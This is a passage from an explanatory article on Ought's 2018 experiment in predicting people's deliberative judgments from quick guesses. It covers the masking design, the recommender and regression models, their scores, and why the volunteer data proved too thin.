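Perhaps the researchers calculated the averages before discarding some of the data, or left out people who had answered very little. They excluded judges with fewer than six judgments from one of their analyses of skill. Ought's guide to the repository shows where to find the answers for each task but gives no counts that would explain the discrepancy. The data are thin either way. Even if the averages are right and the totals are too low, there were only about 3.4 slow judgments for each Fermi question and 2.1 for each political statement.

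### Rating machine-learning papers

In the third game, researchers answered the question "How useful is this paper for your research?" Evans and colleagues chose not to ask whether a conference should accept the paper, which would have called for a more objective assessment. In return for their ratings, players would receive recommendations for other papers.

If two people disagree about a Fermi comparison, at least one of them has made a poor estimate. But two researchers can read a paper with equal care and reasonably disagree about how useful it is, because they work on different problems. Ought explained that a model would need to take into account both the technical details of a new paper and the person's tastes, such as whether they prefer detailed mathematical proofs or explanations in words. On ThinkAgain's front page, Ought told volunteers that the aim was to help build systems that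 predict people's preferences after deliberation, and judging papers was the only game about preferences.

It also removed the temptation to cheat, since nobody can look up how useful a paper will be to them. But with no correct answer, the site couldn't give players feedback on their accuracy or calibration, which was the main reward in the other games. The recommendations offered instead may have been a weak incentive, because good recommendations depend on many ratings, and the first players would have had to contribute before those ratings existed.

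There were also few possible judges, because only a researcher in the field can say whether a machine-learning paper helps with their research, whereas anyone can guess whether a blue whale weighs less than 50,000 kg. Judging a paper carefully also means reading a good part of it. Evans and colleagues did not receive enough ratings to analyse, and they mention the task only in a footnote, without giving the number of ratings.

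They still thought some version of it would be worth trying. In their report, they suggest the judgments a blogger makes when reviewing a non-fiction book, which depend partly on whether the book is factually accurate and partly on whether the blogger learned anything from it. Evans had proposed a simpler format in the December 2017 talk, in which a judge would say which of two options is better.

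## How well did the models predict the slow judgments?

The best model's mean squared error was 29% lower than that of a constant guess of 50% on the Fermi questions, and 10% lower on the political statements. When the researchers left nearly all the slow judgments out of the training data, these improvements shrank to 19% and 7%. In most test cases the models also did not have the judge's own first guess, which makes the results harder to compare with the project's original idea.

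### The task in symbols

Evans and colleagues write *h*(*q*, *u*, *t*) for the probability that judge *u* gives to question *q* at time *t*, where *t* is 0 for the fast judgment, 1 for the medium one and 2 for the slow one. If Alice moves from 50% to 75% to 15% on the claim about Charlie Crist, her three values of *h* are 0.50, 0.75 and 0.15. A model's prediction of *h*(*q*, *u*, *t*) is *ĥ*(*q*, *u*, *t*).

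The models had to predict only slow judgments, for a set *T* of question-judge pairs that the researchers held back for testing. With |*T*| for the number of pairs in that set, the score is:

MSE = (1/|*T*|) Σ [*h*(*q*, *u*, 2) − *ĥ*(*q*, *u*, 2)]², summed over the pairs in *T*

The researchers drew the test pairs at random, so when a model predicted Alice's answer about Crist, its training data usually included her answers to other questions and sometimes included other people's answers about Crist. In the formal definition, *q* also includes the question's text and details such as the speaker, but the models in the published results appear to have used only an ID for each question, because the team could not get language models to learn from so few questions.

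### Hiding slow judgments from the models

Ought's volunteers gave a slow judgment every time they gave a fast one. The researchers therefore hid, or "masked", some of the medium and slow judgments in the training data to imitate a dataset of mostly fast judgments, which would take less time to collect. Under light masking, they removed both the medium and slow judgments for 60% of question-judge pairs and only the slow judgment for another 30%. Under heavy masking, the shares were 90% and 7%.

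| Left in training, per 100 pairs | Fast | Medium | Slow | Longest possible time, Fermi | Longest possible time, PolitiFact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmasked | 100 | 100 | 100 | 425 min | 800 min |
| Light | 100 | 40 | 10 | 95 min | 170 min |
| Heavy | 100 | 10 | 3 | 44 min | 83 min |

The last two columns are calculated from the time budgets and are not in the researchers' report. The calculation assumes that every judge used all the time available, though most judges probably used less. On that assumption, a heavily masked dataset would take about a tenth as much human time to collect as the full one.

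Heavy masking leaves very few slow judgments for training. Three per cent of the data is about 186 slow judgments for Fermi and about 80 for PolitiFact. These are upper limits, because some of the pairs were in the test set.

### The missing first guess

The researchers also removed some judgments from the training data to separate it clearly from the test data, as they explain in a footnote. For every slow judgment in the test set, they deleted the same judge's medium judgment on the same question, and they deleted the fast judgment with a probability of 80%. Judges could leave an answer unchanged, so a medium judgment would often have revealed the slow one.

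About 20 of the 100 test pairs came with the judge's own fast judgment. For the other 80, a model had to predict a slow judgment, such as Alice's about Crist, without the judge's fast judgment of the same claim. Evans and colleagues describe this step as coming before the light and heavy masking, so it presumably applied in the unmasked condition too, although they do not say so explicitly.

Evans had originally planned to give the model that first guess, so the 2018 scores mostly measure performance on a harder problem. They are some evidence of how well other people's answers predict Alice's slow judgment, but much weaker evidence of how well her own fast judgment predicts it. Separate scores for the 20% of pairs that kept a fast judgment would have helped, but the researchers did not publish any.

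### How the models worked

Two of the methods came from Surprise, a Python library of recommendation algorithms. These algorithms don't account for time, so the team treated each judge at each time as a separate person. Alice, for example, became Alice-fast, Alice-medium and Alice-slow. For the Fermi task, this turns 619 judges into 1,857 columns. With 2,379 questions as rows, the grid has about 4.4 million cells, and the volunteers' 18,577 judgments fill 0.4% of them. For PolitiFact, judgments fill 0.25% of the cells.

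To predict someone's answer to a question, K-nearest-neighbours, the simpler of the two, finds people with similar past answers and averages their answers to that question, giving more weight to the closest matches. Suppose Bob-slow gave the blue whale question 20% and has a similarity of 0.9 to Alice-slow, while Carol-medium gave it 60% and has a similarity of 0.3. The prediction for Alice-slow is (0.9 × 20% + 0.3 × 60%) / 1.2 = 30%. The method can also compare questions instead of people.

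According to Surprise's *k-NN inspired algorithms*, the library uses up to 40 neighbours by default and predicts the average of all the ratings if there are too few. Evans and colleagues do not give their settings, but Fermi questions had 2.6 judges on average, with three columns per judge. A typical question therefore had at most about eight answers, too few to supply 40 neighbours.

Matrix factorisation, which the researchers call SVD after singular value decomposition, summarises each person and each question in a few numbers. The formula in Surprise's *Matrix Factorization-based algortihms* is, with the symbols changed to match the task:

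*ĥ* = *μ* + *b*ᵤ + *b*_q + *v*_q · *w*ᵤ

Here *μ* is the average of all the judgments, *b*ᵤ is how far this person's answers tend to be above or below that average, and *b*_q is the same for answers to this question. The last term multiplies each number in a short list for the question by the matching number in a list for the person, then adds up the results. Training adjusts all these numbers to reduce the squared error on known judgments, with a penalty on large values to limit how much a handful of answers can affect the predictions.

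As judges take more time, their answers tend to move away from 50%, towards 0% on some questions and 100% on others. The last term can represent this because it multiplies a value for the question by a value for the judge at a given speed. A constant such as *b*ᵤ can't, because it shifts all of a person's answers in the same direction. If a question has the value +0.4, the term adds 8 percentage points for Alice-fast with a value of 0.2, and 40 for Alice-slow with a value of 1.0. If the question's value is −0.4, the term subtracts the same amounts. But the model has to learn Alice-slow's value from Alice's slow judgments alone, and heavy masking usually leaves none. If masking picks pairs at random, a judge who answered five questions has an 86% chance of losing every slow judgment.

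In that case, nearest neighbours has no past answers to use in matching Alice-slow to anyone, so it predicts the overall average. Matrix factorisation instead sets the unknown person's numbers to zero and predicts *μ* + *b*_q, which still reflects other people's judgments of the question.

Neural collaborative filtering replaces the fixed multiplication in matrix factorisation with a neural network. In *Neural Collaborative Filtering* (2017), He, Nie and colleagues gave each user and each item a learned list of numbers, called an embedding, and fed both into a network that learned to combine them. They showed that matrix factorisation is a special case of this design, and argued that simple multiplication can be too rigid to capture how people and items interact. Their data recorded only whether a user had interacted with an item, such as a film.

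Evans and colleagues adapted the network to produce a sequence of judgments for each pair, one for each time. Alice therefore has a single embedding, rather than one for each time, and her fast, medium and slow judgments all help to train it. They also tried a linear variant, in which the three predictions must lie on a straight line. If it predicts 50% for the fast judgment and 90% for the slow one, it must predict 70% for the medium one.

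Hierarchical Bayesian linear regression ignores who the judges are. It pools everyone's answers to a question and fits a line through them over time. Evans and colleagues do not print the equation, but a model of this type usually has the form:

*h*(*q*, *u*, *t*) ≈ *a*_q + *b*_q *t*

If other judges start near 45% on the blue whale question and end near 15%, the model predicts that Alice, or anyone else, will also end near 15%. "Hierarchical" means that the line for each question also depends on the answers to other questions. The more answers a question has, the more its line depends on them and the less it depends on the typical question's line.

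Ought had suggested that quick judgments could help a model either as noisy labels or as a regulariser, which keeps a model from fitting a few examples too closely. In the regression, they are additional points for fitting the line. Many fast judgments establish where the line starts, and the model then has to infer from other questions how much answers usually change from there.

The last two methods use the correct answers, so they are not practical predictors. The researchers included them to see how much a model would gain from knowing those answers. "Clairvoyant" predicts that every judge will give the correct answer with complete confidence. The blue whale comparison is false, because a blue whale weighs more than 50,000 kg, so the model predicts 0% for every judge. "Clairvoyant Mean" predicts the average probability that judges give to true statements if the statement is true, or to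 false statements if it is false. If judges give false Fermi comparisons an average of 33%, it predicts 33% for the blue whale.

### The scores

In the table, "always 50%" is the score for ignoring the data altogether.

| | Fermi, unmasked | Fermi, light | Fermi, heavy | PolitiFact, unmasked | PolitiFact, light | PolitiFact, heavy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | 0.115 | 0.125 | 0.134 | 0.127 | 0.130 | 0.133 |
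| Matrix factorisation (SVD) | 0.102 | 0.113 | 0.112 | 0.124 | 0.126 | 0.127 |
| Neural, linear variant | 0.137 | 0.141 | 0.141 | 0.131 | 0.135 | 0.135 |
| Neural | 0.136 | 0.136 | 0.138 | 0.130 | 0.131 | 0.129 |
| Hierarchical regression | 0.098 | 0.107 | 0.114 | 0.123 | 0.126 | 0.127 |
| Clairvoyant | 0.216 | 0.216 | 0.216 | 0.242 | 0.242 | 0.242 |
| Clairvoyant Mean | 0.111 | 0.111 | 0.111 | 0.112 | 0.112 | 0.112 |
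| Always 50% | 0.138 | 0.138 | 0.138 | 0.137 | 0.137 | 0.137 |

Always predicting 50% scores about 0.138 here, compared with the 0.25 it would score against the ground truth. The score is lower because the target is the judge's answer, and many slow judgments are far from both 0% and 100%.

| Best score compared with always 50% | Fermi | PolitiFact |
|---|---|---|
| Unmasked | 29% lower | 10% lower |
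| Light masking | 22% lower | 8% lower |
| Heavy masking | 19% lower | 7% lower |

The square root of each score gives the typical error in percentage points. Always guessing 50% is typically off from the slow judgment by 37 points in both tasks. The best unmasked model is off by 31 points on Fermi and 35 on PolitiFact. A prediction that is typically off by 35 points can't replace Alice's considered opinion.

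The regression and matrix factorisation had the best scores throughout, but it is uncertain which of the two was better. Evans and colleagues publish no error bars, and gaps of one or two thousandths are probably noise, since some scores improved slightly when the models had less data. On Fermi, matrix factorisation improved from 0.113 under light masking to 0.112 under heavy masking, and the neural model had its best PolitiFact score under heavy masking.

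Under heavy masking on Fermi, nearest neighbours lost most of its lead over the constant guess, while matrix factorisation kept about 70% of its lead. This would be expected if most judges had no slow judgments left and the two methods used the fallbacks described in the Surprise library's documentation.

The neural models did worse than the researchers expected, given that they represent judges, questions and time together. On Fermi they barely matched the constant guess, and the linear variant did worse than it with any masking. Evans and colleagues attribute this partly to differences between judges being hard to tell from noise. They add that the regression and the linear variant both use a straight line over time, but the regression is built to fit that line to other people's answers to the same question, while the network had to learn which answers to use and failed to.

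Later work suggests that the method itself was also a poor choice for so little data. In *Neural Collaborative Filtering vs. Matrix Factorization Revisited*, Rendle, Krichene and colleagues (2020) carefully tuned plain matrix factorisation on the two datasets that He and colleagues had used. Each algorithm ranked one item that the user had chosen among 100 random ones. On film data, matrix factorisation put the chosen item in the top ten for 72.9% of users, against 70.9% for a neural model. On data from Pinterest, the figures were 89.0% and 87.8%. In a separate test with artificial data, they found that a network needs many examples and parameters to learn to multiply two lists of numbers accurately. Ranking films is not the same as predicting probabilities, but Ought had fewer than 19,000 Fermi judgments, and a network that has to learn multiplication from them starts at a disadvantage.

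### Did the quick guesses help?

The heavy-masking scores are the report's best evidence for the project's main idea. On both tasks, the best model kept roughly two-thirds of its improvement over the constant guess, using data that would have taken about a tenth of the time to collect.

Most of that improvement probably came from fast judgments, because the models had little else to learn from. Under heavy masking, only 10% of Fermi pairs kept a medium judgment, whether or not they also kept a slow one. That is about 620 pairs at most, so at least three-quarters of the 2,379 questions had only fast judgments in the training data. For most test pairs, the judge's own fast judgment was missing too. Other people's 15-second judgments of a Fermi comparison therefore seem to help predict a particular judge's four-minute judgment.

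This still doesn't show that a mixture is the best use of people's time. Ought could have spent the same tenth of the time on complete sets of judgments for a tenth of the pairs. To find out which is better, it would have had to train a model on each dataset and compare the scores. The researchers varied how many slow judgments the models saw but kept all the fast ones except those for the test pairs, so the total time needed to collect the data changed along with the mixture. The pilot held the total time fixed, but it tried only two mixtures and had a different target.

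### What the clairvoyant scores imply about the judges

Evans and colleagues use the clairvoyant models to explore how well a better predictor might do. A little arithmetic on the same scores also gives information about the judges that the researchers do not spell out.

The Clairvoyant model's error is the mean squared difference between the judges' slow judgments and the ground truth, so it is also the judges' own mean squared error, which was 0.216 on Fermi and 0.242 on PolitiFact. Always answering 50% would give an error of 0.25. The Fermi judges' error was 14% lower than that after up to four minutes of thought, and the PolitiFact judges' error was 3% lower after up to eight minutes with a search engine.

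The scores also give the average probability that judges put on the correct side. Let *s* be that probability for a single slow judgment, so that *s* is 0.8 if a judge gives a true statement 80% or a false one 20%. The Clairvoyant model's squared error is (1 − *s*)², and the constant guess's is (*s* − 0.5)². Subtracting one from the other removes the squares:

(1 − *s*)² − (*s* − 0.5)² = 0.75 − *s*

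On average, therefore, *s* equals 0.75 minus the gap between the two scores.

| | Clairvoyant | Always 50% | Gap | Average probability on the correct side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fermi | 0.216 | 0.138 | 0.078 | 67% |
| PolitiFact | 0.242 | 0.137 | 0.105 | 65% |

These are average probabilities, so they can't be compared with the pilot's accuracy figures, which measure how often a judgment fell on the correct side of 50%.

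A rough check on this result is to calculate the error of a model that is given the correct answers and always predicts 67% on the correct side for Fermi. That error would be 0.138 − 0.172² = 0.108, and the equivalent for PolitiFact is 0.116. Clairvoyant Mean, which does almost exactly this, has published scores of 0.111 for Fermi and 0.112 for PolitiFact. The small differences may arise because Clairvoyant Mean uses separate averages for true and false questions, and perhaps because it takes them from the training data.

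Overconfidence accounts for much of the judges' error. If a calibrated judge says 90%, the statement is true nine times in ten, and the expected squared error is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. For any stated probability *h*, it is:

*h*(1 − *h*) = 0.25 − (*h* − 0.5)²

The average of (*h* − 0.5)², which was 0.138 on Fermi, is the score for always predicting 50%. Subtracting it from 0.25 gives the score that calibrated judges as confident as the volunteers would have got, which is 0.112 on Fermi and 0.113 on PolitiFact. The real errors were about twice as large, so the volunteers were evidently not well calibrated. Ought had recruited people who wanted to practise judging probabilities.

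The Clairvoyant model does far worse than a constant guess at predicting these judges. It has every correct answer, but it predicts that the judges will also be correct, and certain. Clairvoyant Mean instead allows for the judges' average doubt. Evans and colleagues take its performance as a sign that a language and reasoning model able to work out the correct answers would improve the predictions.

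That is a reasonable conclusion for PolitiFact, where Clairvoyant Mean's 0.112 is well ahead of the best real model's 0.123. On Fermi, however, the unmasked regression reached 0.098 without knowing any answers, and matrix factorisation reached 0.102. Other people's judgments were more useful there than the correct answers because they reveal mistakes that many people share and how sure people tend to be. Suppose a comparison is false but looks true, and most people end up at 80%. Clairvoyant Mean predicts about 33% for Alice, and the regression predicts about 80%. The regression had fewer judgments of each statement to use on PolitiFact. A model given both the correct answers and other people's judgments might predict better than one given only one of them, but none of the published models combined them.

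It is hard to know how much better any method could have done. Ought reported one informal test, in which Ryan Carey and Tom McGrath predicted slow judgments by hand from the training set. They did about as well as a simple model and found the task very hard. Ought took this as some evidence that the algorithms weren't missing interesting patterns that people could easily see. The evidence is weak because it comes from two people who already knew the project well, and Ought didn't report their scores or how many cases they tried.

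### The baseline nobody reported

The researchers' results do not include a score for the obvious baseline, which is to predict that a person's slow judgment will equal their fast one. If Alice's fast judgment is 70%, for example, the prediction for her slow judgment is also 70%. This requires no training, and the researchers had a fast judgment to go with every slow one. Without that score, we can't tell whether copying the fast judgment would have beaten all their models.

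Copying the fast judgment would probably have beaten always guessing 50%. When Alice starts at 50%, the two predictions match. When she starts at 70%, copying is closer whenever her slow judgment is above 60%. Evans and colleagues found that many fast judgments were exactly 50% and that confident ones were less likely to change, and both findings favour copying. Copying would do badly only if people who leaned one way at first often switched sides or moved back near 50%.

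Comparing copying with the other models would not have been entirely fair, because copying uses the fast judgment, which those models lacked in four cases out of five. A better test would have given every model the fast judgment and measured how much each one improved on repeating it. Evans's table of Alice's estimates does provide the early guesses, and the difficulty there was knowing when to trust them. Without such a test, the scores don't show whether a model can learn to do this.

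### No measure of calibration

The project aimed for well-calibrated predictions, but the published scores aren't enough to determine whether it achieved them. A model could get a mean squared error of 0.123 by being suitably cautious on every question, or by being accurate on some and badly overconfident on others.

Calibration also needs a slightly different definition here than in ordinary forecasting, because a slow judgment is itself a probability, such as 15% or 80%, rather than an event that happens or doesn't. One check would be to take the cases where a model predicted about 70% and see whether the slow judgments averaged 70%. This would show whether the predictions were too extreme or not extreme enough.

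Even if a model passed this check, an overseer could still miss the uncertainty that matters most for safety. Suppose the model predicts 50% for two political statements. Alice will certainly remain undecided about the first, but she will end at either 0% or 100% on the second, and the model can't predict which. Both predictions are right on average, but it would be worth asking Alice to do the research only for the second statement, and an overseer who sees only the 50% can't tell which statement that is.

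The model would also have to give a range, for example by predicting a 90% chance that Alice's slow judgment falls between 5% and 30%. The researchers could then have counted how often the slow judgments fell inside such ranges. Nearest neighbours and matrix factorisation produce only single numbers in their standard form, but Bayesian regression, one of the two best models, produces a distribution of likely answers and could have provided the ranges.

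## Why did the judgments make poor training data?

Most judges answered too few questions for a model to learn how one judge differed from another, and their slow judgments were closer to their fast ones than the researchers had hoped. Evans and colleagues also thought that a single probability gives a model little to learn from. They proposed remedies for all three problems. Some of their explanations fit the published scores better than others.

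### Thinking longer changed too little

Evans and colleagues had wanted fast judgments that were informative but often uncertain or wrong. To check, they plotted each slow judgment against the same judge's fast judgment on the same question and fitted a straight line. Judges who started at 50% tended to move towards 0% or 100%, while those who started confident were less likely to move. Slow judgments were more accurate on average, but the differences were smaller than the researchers had expected.

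The time budgets may be part of the reason. For Fermi judgments, the pilot gave judges 64 times as long in total as for their first answer (320 seconds against 5), while the main experiment gave them only 17 times as long (255 seconds against 15). For PolitiFact judgments, the ratio fell from 27 to 16. By the time volunteers in the main experiment gave a first answer, they had therefore already done some of the thinking that the pilot captured between the fifth and twentieth seconds.

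The time budget was also only an upper limit, and most judges in the pilot stopped well before they reached it. On some questions this was sensible. A judge who can't look up whether a blue whale weighs less than 50,000 kg soon runs out of relevant things to remember, so three more minutes won't help much. Extra time helps more on the question about quarters and the area of Canada, because the judge can improve one estimate and then the other. A search for evidence on a political claim can turn up nothing for several minutes and then settle the matter at once, as when Alice finds Rubio's voting record. A judge who doesn't expect the next few minutes to help will stop, and the slow judgment will then be the same as the medium one.

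Evans and colleagues therefore recommended a task that needs more thought and research, and in which a little more work gives a slightly better answer. Otherwise, they expected people to avoid the extra work unless they were paid well. Gradual improvement would also let researchers record answers at several points between fast and slow.

A difficult task can still be unsuitable, since early guesses about a long calculation can be worthless. Checking the sources of a video lecture is more suitable because each source can raise or lower the viewer's opinion a little, but it would make every slow judgment more expensive.

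### Skill or luck?

The researchers had expected some judges to be better than others overall, and judges to have different strengths, such as science or sport. A model could then have used a judge's record to predict how that judge would answer a new question.

The judges' scores on the Fermi questions varied widely, but luck alone produces a wide spread when people answer only a few questions each. Suppose all the judges are equally skilled, and each has a 70% chance of being right on any question. After five questions, about 17% of them will have a perfect record and about 16% will have two or fewer right.

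Evans and colleagues used a split-half test to separate skill from luck. They divided the Fermi data in half at random, grouped the judges by how they ranked on one half, and measured how well each group did on the other. Only skill carries over from one half to the other. In the example, the judges with perfect records and those with poor ones would both average 70% on their next five questions.

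The researchers randomly split the data in half five times to estimate the uncertainty, leaving out anyone with fewer than six judgments. They could not rule out that the best two-thirds of the judges were all equally accurate. Judges who ranked near the top on one half were not reliably better on the other half than judges who ranked in the middle.

This doesn't prove that those judges were equally good, because real differences also shrink in such a test when each half contains few questions. Suppose half the judges are right 80% of the time and the other half 70%. Over five questions, a judge from the better group beats one from the weaker group only 50% of the time, ties 27% and loses 23%. Judges with five right answers would average about 77% on the next five questions, and judges with two or fewer would average about 73%, a gap of four points instead of the real ten.

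Some of the halves in Ought's data may have been even smaller. If the minimum of six judgments counted the fast, medium and slow answers separately, a judge could qualify with two questions. The graphs looked similar when the researchers raised the minimum, so the result does not seem to depend on the judges with the least data.

A rough calculation shows about how many questions each judge would have needed to answer. A judge who always puts 80% on one side and is right 80% of the time has a squared error of 0.04 for a right answer and 0.64 for a wrong one. The standard deviation of the squared error is 0.24, so the standard error of the judge's mean squared error after *n* questions is 0.24/√*n*.

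| Questions answered | Standard error of the judge's score |
|---|---|
| 5 | 0.107 |
| 10 | 0.076 |
| 50 | 0.034 |
| 500 | 0.011 |

The average slow judgment on Fermi beat a constant answer of 50% by 0.034. After a judge has answered five questions, the uncertainty about their score is three times that margin. It takes about 50 questions for the uncertainty to shrink to the size of the margin.

The draft paper on the pilot, which Evans reproduces, found "plenty of variation" in skill, based on differences in the share of questions each judge answered correctly. It describes no split-half test. The median pilot judge answered 10 or 11 questions, so luck would have produced a wide spread there too.

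Evans and colleagues called this a problem with the design of their experiment. They recommended collecting much more data from each judge and reducing the noise with practice questions, less ambiguous wording and tasks that keep people fully engaged. Practice matters because people answer less consistently while learning a task, and a volunteer who leaves after five questions may still be learning. But practice questions also test volunteers' patience.

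### Too few shared questions

Collaborative filtering also requires judges to answer some of the same questions. Two people who each answer five of the 2,379 Fermi questions, picked at random, have about a 1% chance of sharing at least one question and about a 1 in 28,000 chance of sharing two or more.

The table shows some invented slow judgments. The model has to predict what Alice will say about the blue whale.

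| | London to Amsterdam | Moscow and the clock | Quarters and Canada | Blue whale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 70% | no answer | 85% | ? |
| Bob | 70% | 95% | no answer | 40% |
| Carol | no answer | 90% | no answer | 5% |

Alice and Bob have one question in common, about the drive from London to Amsterdam, and both answered 70%. A nearest-neighbours model may therefore treat Bob as a perfect match for Alice and predict that she will answer 40% to the question about whales. But many people might say 70% about the drive, so agreeing on it is no evidence that the two would agree about whales. Carol could be a marine biologist, like Alice, and a much better guide, but the model can't detect this because she and Alice have no question in common. If Alice and Bob had agreed on 20 questions, their agreement would be unlikely to be a coincidence.

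Some similarity measures make this worse. Cosine similarity, a common one, treats each person's answers to the shared questions as an arrow and compares the arrows' directions. With only one shared question, both arrows point the same way, so Alice and Bob would count as a perfect match even if she had said 10% and he had said 90%.

In this scheme, the people most similar to Alice-slow are Alice-fast and Alice-medium, who have answered all the same questions. But the researchers had deleted most of Alice's fast and medium answers to the test questions, so the model had to rely mostly on other people's answers.

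The hierarchical regression, which ignores who gave each answer, scored best on most of the comparisons. Evans and colleagues took this as further evidence of a problem with the data. The result could mean that the judges were much alike, or that they differed in ways that five answers could not reveal. More answers per judge would help only in the second case.

Another 2018 project gives some reason to doubt that more answers would have been enough. *Agree or Disagree* (Wojatzki, 2018) used over 100,000 judgments from a little over 200 people, or several hundred each, on more than 2,000 assertions about 16 controversial issues. One aim was to predict whether a particular person would agree with a new assertion, such as "Mueller is a fraud", from its text and earlier judgments. The best results were only slightly better than always predicting the majority answer. The comparison is loose,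 because these people were giving opinions, while Ought's judges were trying to get the facts right. But it suggests that individuals can remain hard to predict even with a hundred times as many answers from each.

### Answers that carried little information

Even a long record of someone's answers is of little use if everyone answers alike. Evans and colleagues found that many of the questions were so easy that people answered with 95–100% confidence, and others so difficult that they answered with 50–55%. Alice and Bob will give nearly identical answers to both, however much their knowledge differs. Only the questions in between can show how they differ, and a judge who answers five questions won't see many of those.

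The researchers add that people rarely leaned toward the wrong answer, so slow judgments of true statements generally fell between 60% and 100%. A model that knew which statements were true and predicted 80% for all of them would be within 20 points of any judgment in that range, so its squared error would be at most 0.04. Predicting Bob's 100% for Alice, when she will say 95%, gives a squared error of only 0.0025, so learning to tell the two apart would barely reduce the model's error.

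The published scores do not fit this account well. A judge who gives the correct answer at least 60% has a squared error of at most 0.4² = 0.16, but slow judgments averaged 0.216 on Fermi and 0.242 on PolitiFact, so many judges must have given the correct answer less than 60%.

The same scores also set a minimum for how many slow judgments were on the wrong side of 50%. Let *s* be the probability that a judge puts on the correct side, and *p* the share of judgments with *s* below 50%. The scores imply that the average of (*s* − 0.75)² on Fermi was about 0.115. A judgment on the correct side can contribute at most 0.25² = 0.0625 to that average, and one on the wrong side at most 0.75² = 0.5625. Therefore:

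0.0625(1 − *p*) + 0.5625*p* ≥ 0.115

This gives a *p* of at least 10%, and at least 13% for PolitiFact. The real shares were probably much higher, because they would be this low only if everyone on the wrong side was completely certain. In the pilot, 21% of the slowest Fermi judgments and 35% of the slowest PolitiFact judgments missed the correct side.

The same report's chart of question difficulty also includes questions that the researchers call counter-intuitive, on which judges did worse on average than if they had answered 50%. The answers thus varied considerably, even among statements that were all true or all false. A shortage of variation can't fully explain the models' weak results, because the models could not predict much of the variation that existed.

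Evans and colleagues suggested asking for more informative answers, such as a number, a choice among many categories, or a piece of text like a film review. In the Fermi task, judges could estimate the whale's weight. Two people who are both 95% sure that it exceeds 50,000 kg might have 80,000 kg and 200,000 kg in mind, and the yes-or-no format hides that difference. But more informative answers are harder for a model to predict. Another option is a task that depends partly on taste, like rating papers.

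The report also proposes recording how people reach an answer, either by having judges write out their reasoning or by logging their web searches. In the 2017 talk, Evans had listed scratchpad notes and search histories as data that could help predict slow judgments for new questions without first asking anyone for a quick guess. A search log would show, for example, whether Alice's 50% after two minutes came from finding conflicting evidence or from finding nothing.

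### Predicting the answers by hand

Ryan Carey and Tom McGrath did about as well as a simple model in Ought's informal test, which supports the view that the data were at fault. They knew how the experiment worked and had general knowledge about whales and politicians, which the published models apparently lacked. If that gave them no clear advantage, an algorithm with the same few answers from each judge was unlikely to do much better just by making better use of the obvious clues.

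It can't show that the models had found everything there was to find. People can notice a striking pattern but are bad at combining thousands of weak clues, which is what collaborative filtering is for. The models also lacked at least one useful clue on PolitiFact, which was whether the statement was true. Someone with time to research each statement could have used that.

Two people working by hand would also struggle to make enough predictions for a fair comparison. On PolitiFact, the gap between the best model and a constant guess was about 0.015. If the difference between two predictors' squared errors varied from case to case with a standard deviation of 0.1, they would each have to predict about 180 cases before a gap of that size was twice its standard error. Carey and McGrath could have been somewhat better or worse than the model without anyone being able to tell.

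### What others made of the data

The project attracted little outside comment. At the end of 2018, one reviewer who surveyed the year's AI safety research for potential donors thought the question was important because a model might learn when a 30-second answer is good enough. The reviewer admired the researchers' honesty about their disappointing results, and mentioned having problems with the site too.

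An unsigned set of slides, *Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments*, presents the project as a lesson in how to "spend a million dollars cleverly and get no conference paper". The slides give no source for the million-dollar figure, which is far more than the $227,212 grant that supported this and other work. They mostly repeat limitations the researchers had already listed, and single out the failure to identify really good judges.

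Ought published the data and code on GitHub and expected other people to build models with them. The repository has ten stars, the site's equivalent of bookmarks, and no later study appears to have used the dataset. The researchers had warned in their abstract that it had serious limitations, which probably discouraged others from using it. Other researchers can't easily add to the dataset either, because the repository's script generates new Fermi questions without human answers, and Ought has closed the ThinkAgain site where volunteers used to supply those answers.

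## Could models have learned from the text of the questions?

All the models with published scores worked from people's judgments, except the clairvoyant models, which used the correct answers. A new question has no judgments, so matrix factorisation has no learned *b*_q or *v*_q for it, and the formula reduces to *ĥ* = *μ* + *b*ᵤ. Its prediction for Alice is therefore the same for every new statement, whether it is about Sharia law or Keynesian economics. The hierarchical regression has the same weakness, because it gives every new question the typical question's line.

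Evans and colleagues therefore considered it an important goal to build models that use a question's wording, along with details such as who made the statement. The safety argument also depends on such models, because an assistant that acts on predictions of its overseer's approval will mostly face choices that nobody has rated.

The wording of a question often contains clues to its answer. Ought's guide to its repository uses the example headline "San Juan city council votes unanimously to impeach Trump-hating mayor." Someone who knows nothing about Puerto Rico can notice that a neutral reporter wouldn't write "Trump-hating", and start with a probability below 50% that the headline is true. A model could learn the same clue from other headlines. To predict the slow judgment, it would also have to estimate what a person would find in eight minutes of searching.

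### Word counts and early language models

In the pilot, the team trained a logistic regression on the text alone. The model added up weighted features of each statement and turned the total into a probability that the statement was true. Some of the features came from word2vec, which represents each word as a list of numbers, with similar lists for words that appear in similar contexts. The team built others by hand. For Fermi questions, they counted the terms, quantities, characters, plus signs and minus signs. Evans's slides reproduce the draft paper only up to the words "is almost" in the sentence that reports the result, so the excerpt doesn't show whether the model was almost as accurate as the others or almost useless.

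Such counts describe how a question looks, which can be misleading. The question about Moscow and the clock is long but easy for many people, while the short question about the bushpig is harder.

Evans and colleagues tried various language models on the main dataset but found it difficult to train or fine-tune them without overfitting, and did not publish the results. A model overfits when it learns peculiarities of its training examples that don't hold for new ones. If only Alice judges the claim about Charlie Crist, and her final judgment is 15%, a language model may learn that people give 15% to statements containing the word "Ponzi". Because so many statements had only one slow judgment, the data could do little to correct such mistakes.

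The researchers gave two reasons for the failure. They had fewer than 2,500 questions for each task, and predicting whether people will find a question hard takes knowledge of the world as well as of language.

The most obvious remedy they saw was to collect a dataset of millions of questions, with mostly fast judgments to keep the cost down. One 30-second judgment on each of a million political statements would take about 8,300 hours, or four years of full-time work. At eight minutes each, the judgments would take 67 years. They added that it remained to be seen how well this would work for predicting slow judgments.

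PolitiFact could not have supplied a million statements. DeVerna, Yan and colleagues collected its entire archive from 2007 to October 2024 for *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (2025) and got 25,224 items. Ought's script, however, could generate any number of Fermi questions, and Ought suggested that even questions without human answers might improve the part of a model that processes language. But a script tends to recombine the same quantities and operations, so a million of its questions would probably be less varied than a million political claims.

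Evans and colleagues also suggested switching to a task that suited the pre-trained language models of the time, such as one related to sentiment analysis (detecting whether a text is positive or negative). The wording of a film review reveals much of what its writer thought, so a model needs few outside facts. But this change would conflict somewhat with the project's aim of using AI-complete tasks. If a 2018 model could do well from wording alone, the task would probably involve less of the research and reasoning that make slow judgments expensive.

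### Do language models now know the answers?

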